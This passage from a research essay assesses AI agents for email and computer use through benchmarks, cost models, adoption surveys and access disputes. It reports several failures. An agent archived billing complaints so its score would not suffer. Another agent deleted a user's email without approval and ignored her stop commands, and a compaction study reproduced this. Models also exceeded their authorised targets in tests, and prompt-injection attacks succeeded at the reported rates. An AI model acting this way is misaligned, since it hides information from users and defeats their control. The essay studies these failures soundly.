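| Coordinating several steps | 3 of 17 |
| Changing the calendar | 2 of 12 |
| Reading the calendar | 1 of 12 |

The low score for reading messages is compatible with ART-E's 96% because the tasks are different. One of the message-reading tasks requires the agent to calculate the share of unread messages from each sender, keep the senders above 50% and sort them, which is closer to a database query than to looking up a date.

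The overall pass rate is a poor estimate of how much email an agent could handle. When an agent moves a message and then checks the mailbox, the mailbox appears unchanged, which could confuse a careful agent. Some tasks involve functions or people missing from the test setup. Even so, Sonnet passed 48% of the 54 tasks that a later screening removed for such reasons, and only 28% of the others. It also passed only 2 of the 17 tasks labelled basic. Something in the grading or the choice of tasks must be distorting these scores. The pass mark was also lenient, since an agent could pass a task with half marks if every check marked critical succeeded. Singh and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and none of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

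Even an agent that sorts email well needs the right goal. In one test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an agent sorted mail for a fictional product manager who wanted to see everything from customers. Its instructions also said that messages about billing complaints would count against its performance score. In a published example, the agent archived all four billing messages that it should have forwarded or flagged, so the manager would not have seen them in the inbox. The conflicting score is a more likely cause than an inability to recognise complaints.

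Drafting is the part of email management that people already delegate most easily. Ho wrote in 2025 that models could produce reasonable-sounding emails much faster than any person. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment in 66 firms, in which office workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. This is evidence that AI helps people with email, but it doesn't show how many messages they could safely have left to the tool.

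### Email tasks that involve other programs

Handling many emails requires doing something outside the mailbox. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such tasks using a simulated personal computer. The computer belongs to Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*, and holds 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions, along with his chats, food orders and browsing history. One trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank charges, calendar, email and chats.

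The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In one, the agent must look through a group chat, find colleagues to invite to a fan club, draft the invitation and put a watch party in the calendar. In another, it must work out from the user's credit-card balance whether he can afford two trips he has already booked. A language model judged each attempt against a list of requirements. The table gives the results from June 2026.

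| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Binary completion with seven or more programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that needed a single program and 36% of those that needed seven or more. Extra programs made the work harder, but its success rate fell much less than it would have if each program carried a separate 66% chance of success. In that case, it would have completed about 5% of the tasks with seven programs. Singh and colleagues found a similar decline, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passing 38% of tasks that involved one area, such as messages, and 17% of those that involved three.

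In August, *Qwen-CUA* reported MyPCBench scores of 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.3% for GPT-5.5, both using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 had scored 29.3% in June, when it also had a command line, so the two sets of results shouldn't be read as one trend.

Newer models are probably better at this work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can organise a calendar, update customer records and draft research summaries in a user's email. In a simulation of real delays on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75, though neither figure is specific to email.

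### Whether agents use the information they have

Ho's emails suggest that agents mainly need more information about the user, but the tests with simulated users suggest this would not be enough on its own.

In MyPCBench, everything the agent needed was on the computer. Jang and colleagues sorted the explanations for failed requirements into five types, two of which made up about three-quarters of the 884 failures. In 354 cases the agent declared the task finished too soon, and in 323 it never opened a program it needed. Only 31 failures involved invented facts about the user. GPT models accounted for 235 of the early finishes, so the pattern differs between developers.

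Eleven tasks required the agents to work out a preference that nobody had written down, such as the user's usual tip on food deliveries, which he wanted to set as a default. Claude Opus 4.6 completed nine and GPT-5.5 completed five.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking whether each of a user's requirements came up during a task, whether the agent engaged with it, and whether the result satisfied it. Most failures to meet a requirement occurred after the agent had the relevant information.

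Agents often failed even with extensive records of someone's life, which counts against one of the reasons Mowshowitz gives for the slow progress of assistants, that they know too little about their users. But a simulated computer contains the answer by design, so the tests can't show how often a real one lacks it. An agent handling Ho's second email could search perfectly and still not find the answer.

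### When it pays to act without asking

An agent that drafts a reply to Dana can send it or wait for the user to read it. The better choice depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Let *k* be the time it takes to check a draft, *C* the time lost to a wrong message and *e* the share of messages that are wrong. Checking costs *k* for every message, while not checking costs *eC* per message on average. Acting unchecked therefore pays only if

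*e* < *k* / *C*.

If checking a message takes 20 seconds and a wrong message loses the user 30 minutes, skipping the check saves time only when fewer than about 1.1% of messages are wrong (20 / 1,800 seconds). With an agent that gets 98% of its messages right, the user would lose more time to errors than they saved by not checking.

The limit changes greatly with the cost of an error. These costs are only illustrations.

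| Mistake | Time lost | Highest error rate at which skipping a 20-second check pays |
|---|---|---|
| A newsletter in the wrong folder | 1 minute | 33% |
| A call on the wrong day, soon noticed | 5 minutes | 6.7% |
| A wrong message to a customer | 30 minutes | 1.1% |
| A quote with the wrong price | 8 hours | 0.07% |

This is why people can automate sorting long before they automate sending. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because checking a folder takes less time than checking a letter. If checking the folder takes two seconds, the error limit for filing the newsletter falls from 33% to 3.3%. An agent with an error rate of 2% would still be accurate enough to file newsletters by itself, but not to write to customers.

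The same calculation applies to ART-E's scores. If a user can check an answer in 20 seconds and the error rate is 4%, skipping the check saves time on average whenever a wrong answer wastes less than about eight minutes. At o3's 10% error rate, the limit is a little over three minutes. Both limits would be somewhat higher if some of the failures were reports that the agent had found nothing.

The formula assumes that the user catches every mistake, but people who have just approved fifty good drafts probably don't read the next one very carefully. If users catch only 70% of mistakes, checking is worth less, and the limit for a wrong message to a customer rises from 1.1% to 1.6%.

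An agent is much more useful if it can tell which messages are risky. Suppose it writes 100 replies, of which 90 are routine with an error rate of 0.3% and 10 are difficult with an error rate of 15%. Checking them all takes 2,000 seconds. If they are all sent unchecked, the expected time lost to mistakes is about 3,190 seconds. If the agent sends the routine replies and asks about the difficult ones, the expected total is about 690 seconds (200 for checking and 490 for the remaining mistakes).

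Models have been getting better at staying within their permissions, at least in developers' own tests. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, respecting an explicit limit is easier than guessing that a user would want to see a particular email before the agent acts on it.

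Users also need to see an agent handle many messages before they can know that its error rate is low enough. If it handles 270 messages in a row without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.1%. They would need about 4,300 messages without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.07%. Both figures assume that future messages will resemble past ones.

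### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, without her approval. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced on 23 February, she had asked it to look at her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." Her screenshots show it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list.

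The screenshots also show her using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue attributed this to compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that it fits in the context window. She said the same procedure had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, she called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the small inbox had made her overconfident.

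Her explanation is plausible but leaves some questions open. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored new ones. Another user told her that the single word "stop" would have ended the run, which suggests that the harness didn't treat her longer messages as a command to abort. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails, since the account is Yue's own.

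One case like this can show that a failure is possible, even for a user who knows a lot about AI safety. Someone has to repeat the situation many times to learn how often the failure happens, and change one thing at a time across those repeats to find which of several causes was responsible.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete email, and asked it to suggest deletions but not make them until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using the same kind of summary prompt as in Yue's case. The agent then received a short message that told it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything.

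In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted at least one without permission afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). This is good evidence that losing the instruction was a major cause of the deletions.

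The loss of the instruction during compaction was probably not the only cause of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. The message telling the agent to continue also came only after compaction, and the model may sometimes have taken it for approval. A harness that preserved every instruction would therefore have prevented many of the deletions but not all of them.

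Wang and colleagues then tested other instructions and other ways of summarising long conversations. On average, only 17% of the inserted instructions survived. In recordings of one tool-using agent, about 90% survived when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the conversation grew towards 100,000 tokens. This fits Yue's experience with a small inbox and a large one.

Their remedy was a separate program that extracts the user's standing instructions and adds them to the summary. With it, more than 90% of the instructions were kept, and models chose the compliant answer to 93% to 96% of the follow-up questions. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right half the time. Still, the fix required no change to the model. Remembering an instruction to wait is thus partly a software engineering problem, and a larger model would not solve it if the harness discarded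 the instruction.

### Mail from strangers

An email agent also has to ignore instructions from people other than its user. The model receives the user's request and the text of a stranger's email in the same context window, and the wording alone doesn't reliably identify whose instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this. Email agents are especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can send them text, and they may be able to read private messages and send new ones. Anthropic makes a similar point about browser agents, which read many things that could contain malicious instructions and can take many actions useful to an attacker.

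*Qwen-CUA* compares four models on RedTeamCUA, a test in which agents do ordinary tasks in software planted with text meant to redirect them.

| Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 70.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | 74.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 0.7% |

RedTeamCUA uses a file-sharing service, a team chat and a discussion forum, but no email. A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that an agent is bad at the task. In the team chat, 7.6% of attacks on Qwen-CUA succeeded, but it completed only 32.6% of its ordinary tasks there.

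A separate test does use email. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 20% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6% against both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 2% against Claude Opus 4.6. The 2% rate is one success in 50 cases, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

Results also depend heavily on the attack and on the safeguards around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted almost every attack in RedTeamCUA, but VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own browser tests, 31.5% of attempts against it succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without the additional safeguards, the rate had been 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was 5.9% for Mythos Preview, so the models themselves were also becoming more resistant.

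Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agent safety, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than when typed directly into the chat. Email agents mostly face attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

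These improvements are large, but an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each email independently had a 16.4% chance of success, four would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.7%, it would take about a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one message will often resist similar ones. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

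The user can limit what a deceived agent is able to do, so protection doesn't have to come entirely from larger pretraining or more practice. An agent that can only save drafts, like one restricted to Google's Gmail tools, cannot email private messages to a stranger. This limit is likely to outlast most of the others because of the rule for acting unchecked. If a successful attack loses the user a month of work, or 160 hours, skipping a 20-second check saves time on average only if fewer than one message in 28,800 leads to such an attack. A test with 129 scenarios cannot establish a rate that low, even if every attack in it fails.

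## Agents in everyday use: adoption, cost and access

Outside a test, an agent also has to be worth its price and have access to the websites it needs. How agents sold to the public fare therefore reflects price and access as well as ability. The evidence comes from reviewers' trials, developers' usage records, surveys, and firms that use agents.

### From Operator to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced its first computer-use agent, Operator, in January 2025 with a video in which an employee showed it a handwritten list of five groceries to order. In June the journalist Timothy Lee tried the same task with 16 items, as he describes in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025). Operator at first misread the list, reading "(5)" after bananas as 15. It easily found the nearest branch of the right shop, then put 13 of the 16 items in the basket. On a second attempt it was logged out partway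 through, and after Lee logged it back in it wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, compared with under four minutes when Lee did it himself.

Anthropic's agent and Manus, from a Chinese start-up, did even worse than Operator. One person's trial can show where an agent fails, though not how often. Operator made reading errors, lost track of items and recovered badly from an interruption. It had the complete list, so these failures didn't come from a lack of facts about its user.

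Lee expected developers to fix these flaws but didn't expect such agents to catch on, because shopping on a website through an agent seemed clumsier, with no obvious benefit. ChatGPT agent, which followed in July, could still get stuck on a drop-down menu. Perplexity, an AI start-up, took a different approach in 2025 with Comet, a web browser with an optional built-in agent.

By 2026 people could choose from many more agents, including OpenClaw, the open-source agent involved in the Yue incident, and Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that could shop on other companies' sites. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Almost two years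 after Anthropic released its first version of computer use, Forlini wrote that the technology was still not a mainstream part of how most people worked on a computer.

### Surveys and usage data

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but the share that had deployed agents was in single digits for nearly every business function. Since most of these organisations were already using AI, general suspicion of it can't explain much of the gap.

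A later survey found more use, mainly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% had moved beyond experiments and pilots with agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported use beyond this stage in IT (12%), knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%).

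These figures only loosely measure the ability to operate third-party software. The survey counted any AI system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. An agent that files documents in a company's own database would qualify, even if it could not use a supplier's website. Respondents also reported whether their organisation used agents, not how many tasks the agents finished.

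OpenAI's economists estimated that ChatGPT's web-reading agents helped to answer about 50 million shopping queries a day, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Examples include requests to recommend a laptop under $1,000 or find the price of running shoes. Many people evidently want help with shopping, but here they are asking for information and still do the buying themselves.

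### Why coding agents spread first

Useful coding agents existed in 2025, when Cotra still had no assistant that could book a flight. Their lead over other agents varied by industry. In the McKinsey survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, and a similar share said the same of AI agents in general. But 31% of respondents at technology companies reported scaled agents in software engineering, about three times the share among all respondents.

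Coding may lead for at least five reasons: programs are text, a computer can test them, public examples are plentiful, a programmer can discard a bad change, and the people who build agents are themselves programmers. Because all five are true of coding, coding alone can't show which ones matter. Work that has only some of these advantages is more informative.

Letting agents operate software through text does not by itself make them reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, where agents reach business applications only through APIs. On EmailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only a third of the tasks, although nearly every command it issued ran without an error. In both tests, agents do not have to click through an interface, but they still have to work out what each task requires.

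Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who doubted Moravec's paradox, argues that reversible errors help explain why some agents were already useful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in April 2025, he said he found research agents, which search the web and write a report, more useful than shopping agents. A research agent produces something for a person to read and takes no costly action. No program can fully check such a report, so an agent can be useful without producing machine-checkable results. Email also suggests that reversibility matters. Models have enormous amounts of correspondence to learn from, and people readily let them draft messages but are more reluctant to let them send them.

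Results that a program can check probably matter more for training agents than for using them. Developers improved screen-based agents quickly once they had built tens of thousands of tasks with checking programs. For code, many of the checks already existed as ordinary software tests. Users may only need a person to be able to check the output quickly. Stanford HAI finds the largest productivity gains in structured work that is easy to monitor, with 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support. However, its highest figure is a 50% gain in marketing output, even though no test can establish whether an advertisement is good.

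The hardest explanation to isolate is that programmers built agents for themselves first. The pattern in technology companies fits this explanation, but a simpler one could be that those companies write the most software. Tinkoff and colleagues found that consumer-goods companies most often used agents in marketing and sales, and that advanced manufacturers used them in supply chains and production. Coding agents have also spread well beyond software companies. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents, and the share in healthcare was close behind that in technology.

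Research agents are the best guide to what to expect from agents that operate third-party software. Like coding agents, they work in text, have abundant data and make mistakes that are easy to undo, and they became useful early without automatic tests. Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent buys or sends something, and a larger model doesn't make them easier to undo.

### What a task costs

In June 2026, an attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, which would cost $64 at an illustrative rate of $40 an hour. The agent cost about as much per attempt as the person, and it failed four out of five attempts.

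Using screenshots is expensive because the harness resends old ones to the model at every step. Suppose a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, the harness keeps 15 of them on average, and a task takes 200 steps. The model reads 200 × 15 × 1,500 = 4.5 million tokens of images, which would cost $45 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. Developers can reduce this considerably because OpenAI charges separate rates for input it has already stored. Output costs $50 per million tokens, so 500 tokens per step would add $5.

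A model that costs less to run doesn't always do the work more cheaply. Steel.dev's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard gives the cost of running three cheaper models through the whole test, and the table shows these as costs per task.

| Model, June 2026 | Cost per attempt | Tasks finished | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72 | 20.6% | about $350 |
| Kimi 2.6 | $6.60 | 4.6% | about $140 |
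| Qwen 3.7-Plus | $3.80 | 2.8% | about $140 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | about $50 |

MiniMax M3 looks like a bargain until one asks who finds out which five of the 108 tasks it finished. Let *a* be the price of an attempt, *k* the cost of checking the result, *s* the chance that the agent succeeds and *h* the cost of doing the job oneself. A user who tries the agent first and redoes its failures pays *a* + *k* + (1 − *s*)*h* on average. That is less than *h* only if

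*a* + *k* < *s* · *h*.

With *h* at $64, the right-hand side for MiniMax M3 is $2.96, which is the limit on the combined cost of an attempt and checking it. After paying for the attempt, the user has 56 cents left for checking, or about 50 seconds of work at $40 an hour. For Claude Opus 4.8, the limit was $13, far below the price of an attempt. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard later showed Claude Opus 5 finishing 44.3% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting, and that rate raises the limit to about $28. If checking takes 15 minutes, or $10, an attempt has to cost less than $18.

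The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no useful work and no damage. A half-finished expense report may save some time, so the true limit could be higher. It could also be lower if the user has to undo the agent's mistakes before starting again. Many chores are also worth far less than $64. Lee's grocery order took under four minutes, so even a free and faultless agent would have saved less than four minutes.

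Speed has improved more clearly than cost. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, just over half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took, and scored higher. The median task takes a person more than twice as long, although OpenAI tested only the tasks that work offline. In 2025 Operator was at least seven times slower than Lee. Part of the recent gain came from outside the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra and an updated harness together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times faster than before. Customers can also pay double for up to twice the speed.

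About a fifth of respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had constrained their organisations' use of AI, though most planned to invest more. Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that cost barriers would probably not last long. If that is right, the price of an attempt will stop mattering for most office work, but users will still have to spend time checking the agent's work.

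### Websites that refuse agents

A website's owner can refuse access to an agent, however well the agent works. Amazon has done this more than most site owners. In November 2025 it added rules against two of OpenAI's web programs, including the one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail. It had already acted against programs from Meta, Google and Perplexity.

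Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's lawyer wrote again on 31 October 2025, accusing Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but temporarily banned Comet's agent from the store. An appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case.

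The outcome depended on how the agent works. When a user asks Comet's agent to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The federal law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's servers.

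Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages and fills in boxes, whereas the agent acts on its own, under the direction of Perplexity's servers. On 4 August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sided with Perplexity, cancelled the ban and returned the case to the lower court. Judge Smith (2026) reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that "whoever" refers to a person or a company and that the agent is a tool, so the user is the one who enters Amazon's store, with the tool's help.

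The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a law against hacking, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Smith limits the ruling to the facts before the panel, and the outcome might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's own machines and contacts the store from there. The ruling means that Amazon probably can't use the CFAA to keep this agent out, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents.

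The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had begun to block Meta's Muse the evening before. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to.

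Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which suggests a commercial motive, because whoever runs the agent can decide what the customer sees first. By 24 September Amazon was planning to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

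Better models could make it harder for Amazon to detect and block agents but wouldn't settle the dispute. Browsers normally send websites a short text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. If Comet had used it to identify its agent, Amazon could have blocked the agent at once. A more skilful agent that didn't identify itself might be difficult to tell from a human shopper. A more honest agent would identify itself and be blocked, so it could be less useful to its owner in this respect.

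The remaining questions are commercial. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the largest companies can agree on common rules, who will pay whom, and how much demand there is from shoppers. Amazon says food-delivery apps and travel agencies already respect other businesses' decisions about whether to take part. If agents follow that model, their access to third-party software will depend on thousands of separate agreements. No amount of pretraining or practice would remove that limit, and the limit is not evidence about which of the two makes agents capable.

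### Dependability and trust at work

Amazon also builds its own browser agents, and its AGI Lab has described what it took to get businesses to use them. The first problem in the lab's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?* is that an agent that completes each step with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability only *p*ⁿ. Each step usually worked, but whole tasks failed too often for the system to be useful in practice.

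Clicking caused some of the trouble. When a person clicks a button, the browser registers the pointer arriving, the mouse button going down and coming back up, and then the click. Websites can respond to any of these events, and some expect them in a particular order. The team's first version sent only the final click, which often worked but sometimes failed. The second imitated the whole sequence and was more reliable, but it took constant maintenance. The team eventually moved to Playwright, an open-source browser tool whose contributors had already dealt with many of the odd cases. A larger model would not have supplied the missing mouse events, which took the kind of ordinary engineering Kokotajlo had in mind in 2023 when he blamed "schlep" for slow progress.

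The team reports reliability above 90% in early business uses. That can still leave many failures, because a company may run a workflow 10,000 times a day. At exactly 90%, 1,000 of those runs would fail, and someone would have to find them.

At one logistics company, the agent was accurate in the team's tests but saved employees no time. They ran it in the background, then watched the mouse move in case it made a mistake. Employees finished faster only after the team replaced the moving picture with a black window, ran 20 to 30 sessions at once and presented the results in a form that people could check quickly. The same agent began to save time without any reported change in its ability, although this is one team's account of its own product.

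The employees' worry was reasonable. In OpenAI's test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so almost half the time. The test drew on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Forlini, OpenAI then delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards, increased its monitoring and further isolated its training environments, although some critics doubt the monitoring is enough.

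Exceeding a target is a different kind of failure from Operator forgetting the pineapple, because finding a way around an obstacle takes skill. Greater skill without better judgement could make agents exceed their targets more often. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, never exceeded its target in the test, so skill and judgement can improve together. But the tasks were difficult or impossible, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in its products, so customers can't infer from the results how often an agent would overstep in ordinary work.

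A separate safeguard can provide some of the supervision. When OpenAI added Auto-review, which can block actions the agent proposes, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes in the company's computer-use safety test fell from 22.0% to 4.3%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell less, from 2.4% to 1.8%. With the safeguard, the older model's rate was within two percentage points of the newer model's rate without it.

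### Learning from real failures

Narayanan gives a more general reason to expect such products to spread slowly. He accepts that agents can learn to handle unusual cases without anyone programming each one, but he thinks much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. Developers must wait for failures to occur, and people may not want to suffer them. In the conversation with Cotra, he calls this a speed limit on AI development.

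Suppose, for example, that a problem at checkout affects one order in 10,000, and an agent needs 30 examples to learn to handle it. The agent then needs about 300,000 real orders. A service with 1,000 customers who each order once a week would take almost six years to collect them, while one with a million customers would take about two days. An agent good enough to attract many users can therefore improve very quickly, while one that isn't may stay bad for a long time. A large shop that blocks agents also prevents them from learning from the failures they would have had there.

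Cotra replies that agents may not need so much experience of real tasks. If practice on games, code and simulated software transfers well, ten million attempts there might reduce the number of real examples an agent needs for a job from ten million to 10,000. She also disputes that reliability has to come from fixing rare failures one by one. She thinks models lack one or two specific abilities, mainly noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from little data, and that much of the unreliability should disappear once those reach human level.

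Cotra and Narayanan both hold versions of reading 3, in which practice has to grow along with pretraining, but they disagree about where the practice can take place. Narayanan said that strong generalisation from games, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He also said he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make the agents of that time reliable.

The training experiments since then favour Cotra on desktop software. Jin and colleagues' small model was given practice only on imitation applications, and it became much better at using real ones it had not been trained on. The evidence from live websites is more favourable to Narayanan. The Qwen Team found weaknesses there that its standard tests had missed, and the Amazon team describes dealing with websites' peculiarities as "whack-a-mole". The limit seems real, but simulation has already eased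 it more than Narayanan's argument implied.

Cotra also asked Narayanan what he would make of a general assistant that, in 2025 or 2026, could send email and book flights well enough for him to want it. He answered that it would be a big shift, because half a dozen barriers would have been overcome at once. Some of those barriers are now much lower, since agents are faster, finish far more long tasks and resist hostile instructions better. But a shopping agent that the largest online shop refuses to serve still falls short of the assistant Cotra described.

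### Work that is hard to hand over

Even with no barriers to using an agent, people might have little for it to do. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern suggests that anyone who can't find a use for AI imagine giving the job to a person who works for free but has no memory of them and communicates only by email. If that wouldn't help either, Gwern argues, the AI's lack of intelligence isn't the problem.

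On this argument, organisations have few roles suited to AI because they developed without it. Any firm that could prosper only with a tireless but forgetful reader of documents would have failed before AI existed, so the surviving firms have arranged their work around people. To use AI well, they have to write down what their employees already know, give it access to their records and change who does what, and some employees will resist.

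Gwern gives the example of a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them. The essay was worth about $100 to Gwern, and advice from the language models of the time added less than 5% of that. The models could probably have written the piece, but only with access to years of Gwern's notes, training on Gwern's style and a way to edit the website directly. With all that in place, Gwern would gladly have paid $100 for each such essay, or about $1,000 a month, compared with actual spending of about $50.

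The McKinsey survey offers some support for this. About 6% of respondents worked at the organisations that gained most from AI. These organisations differed from the rest partly in that they redesigned their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. But well-run companies may be better both at redesigning workflows and at gaining from AI, so the survey can't show that the redesign caused the gains.

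Some failures still count against the agent under Gwern's test. A stranger working for free could have ordered Lee's groceries from the list alone, so Operator lacked the ability to do that job. The stranger would also have failed on three of Ho's four emails, and no improvement to the agent would have changed that unless someone also gave it the facts.

Low adoption is therefore weaker evidence that agents are incapable than it looks. As a rough illustration, suppose that agents capable of office chores would still see little use 60% of the time, because of blocked websites, prices and old habits, and that incapable ones would see little use 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability that agents are capable from 50% to only about 39% after learning that few people use them, but raise it to about 89% after learning that many do.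 The 60% and 95% are guesses, but wide use is stronger evidence than low use whenever capable products often go unused and bad ones seldom catch on.

Some facts about adoption are better evidence of an agent's ability than the overall level. If people give up on an agent because it makes mistakes, as Lee did, that is evidence against its ability. If they never try it, or find that the site has blocked it, that is very little evidence. The most useful figure would be the share of chores that regular users hand over again after checking the first result.
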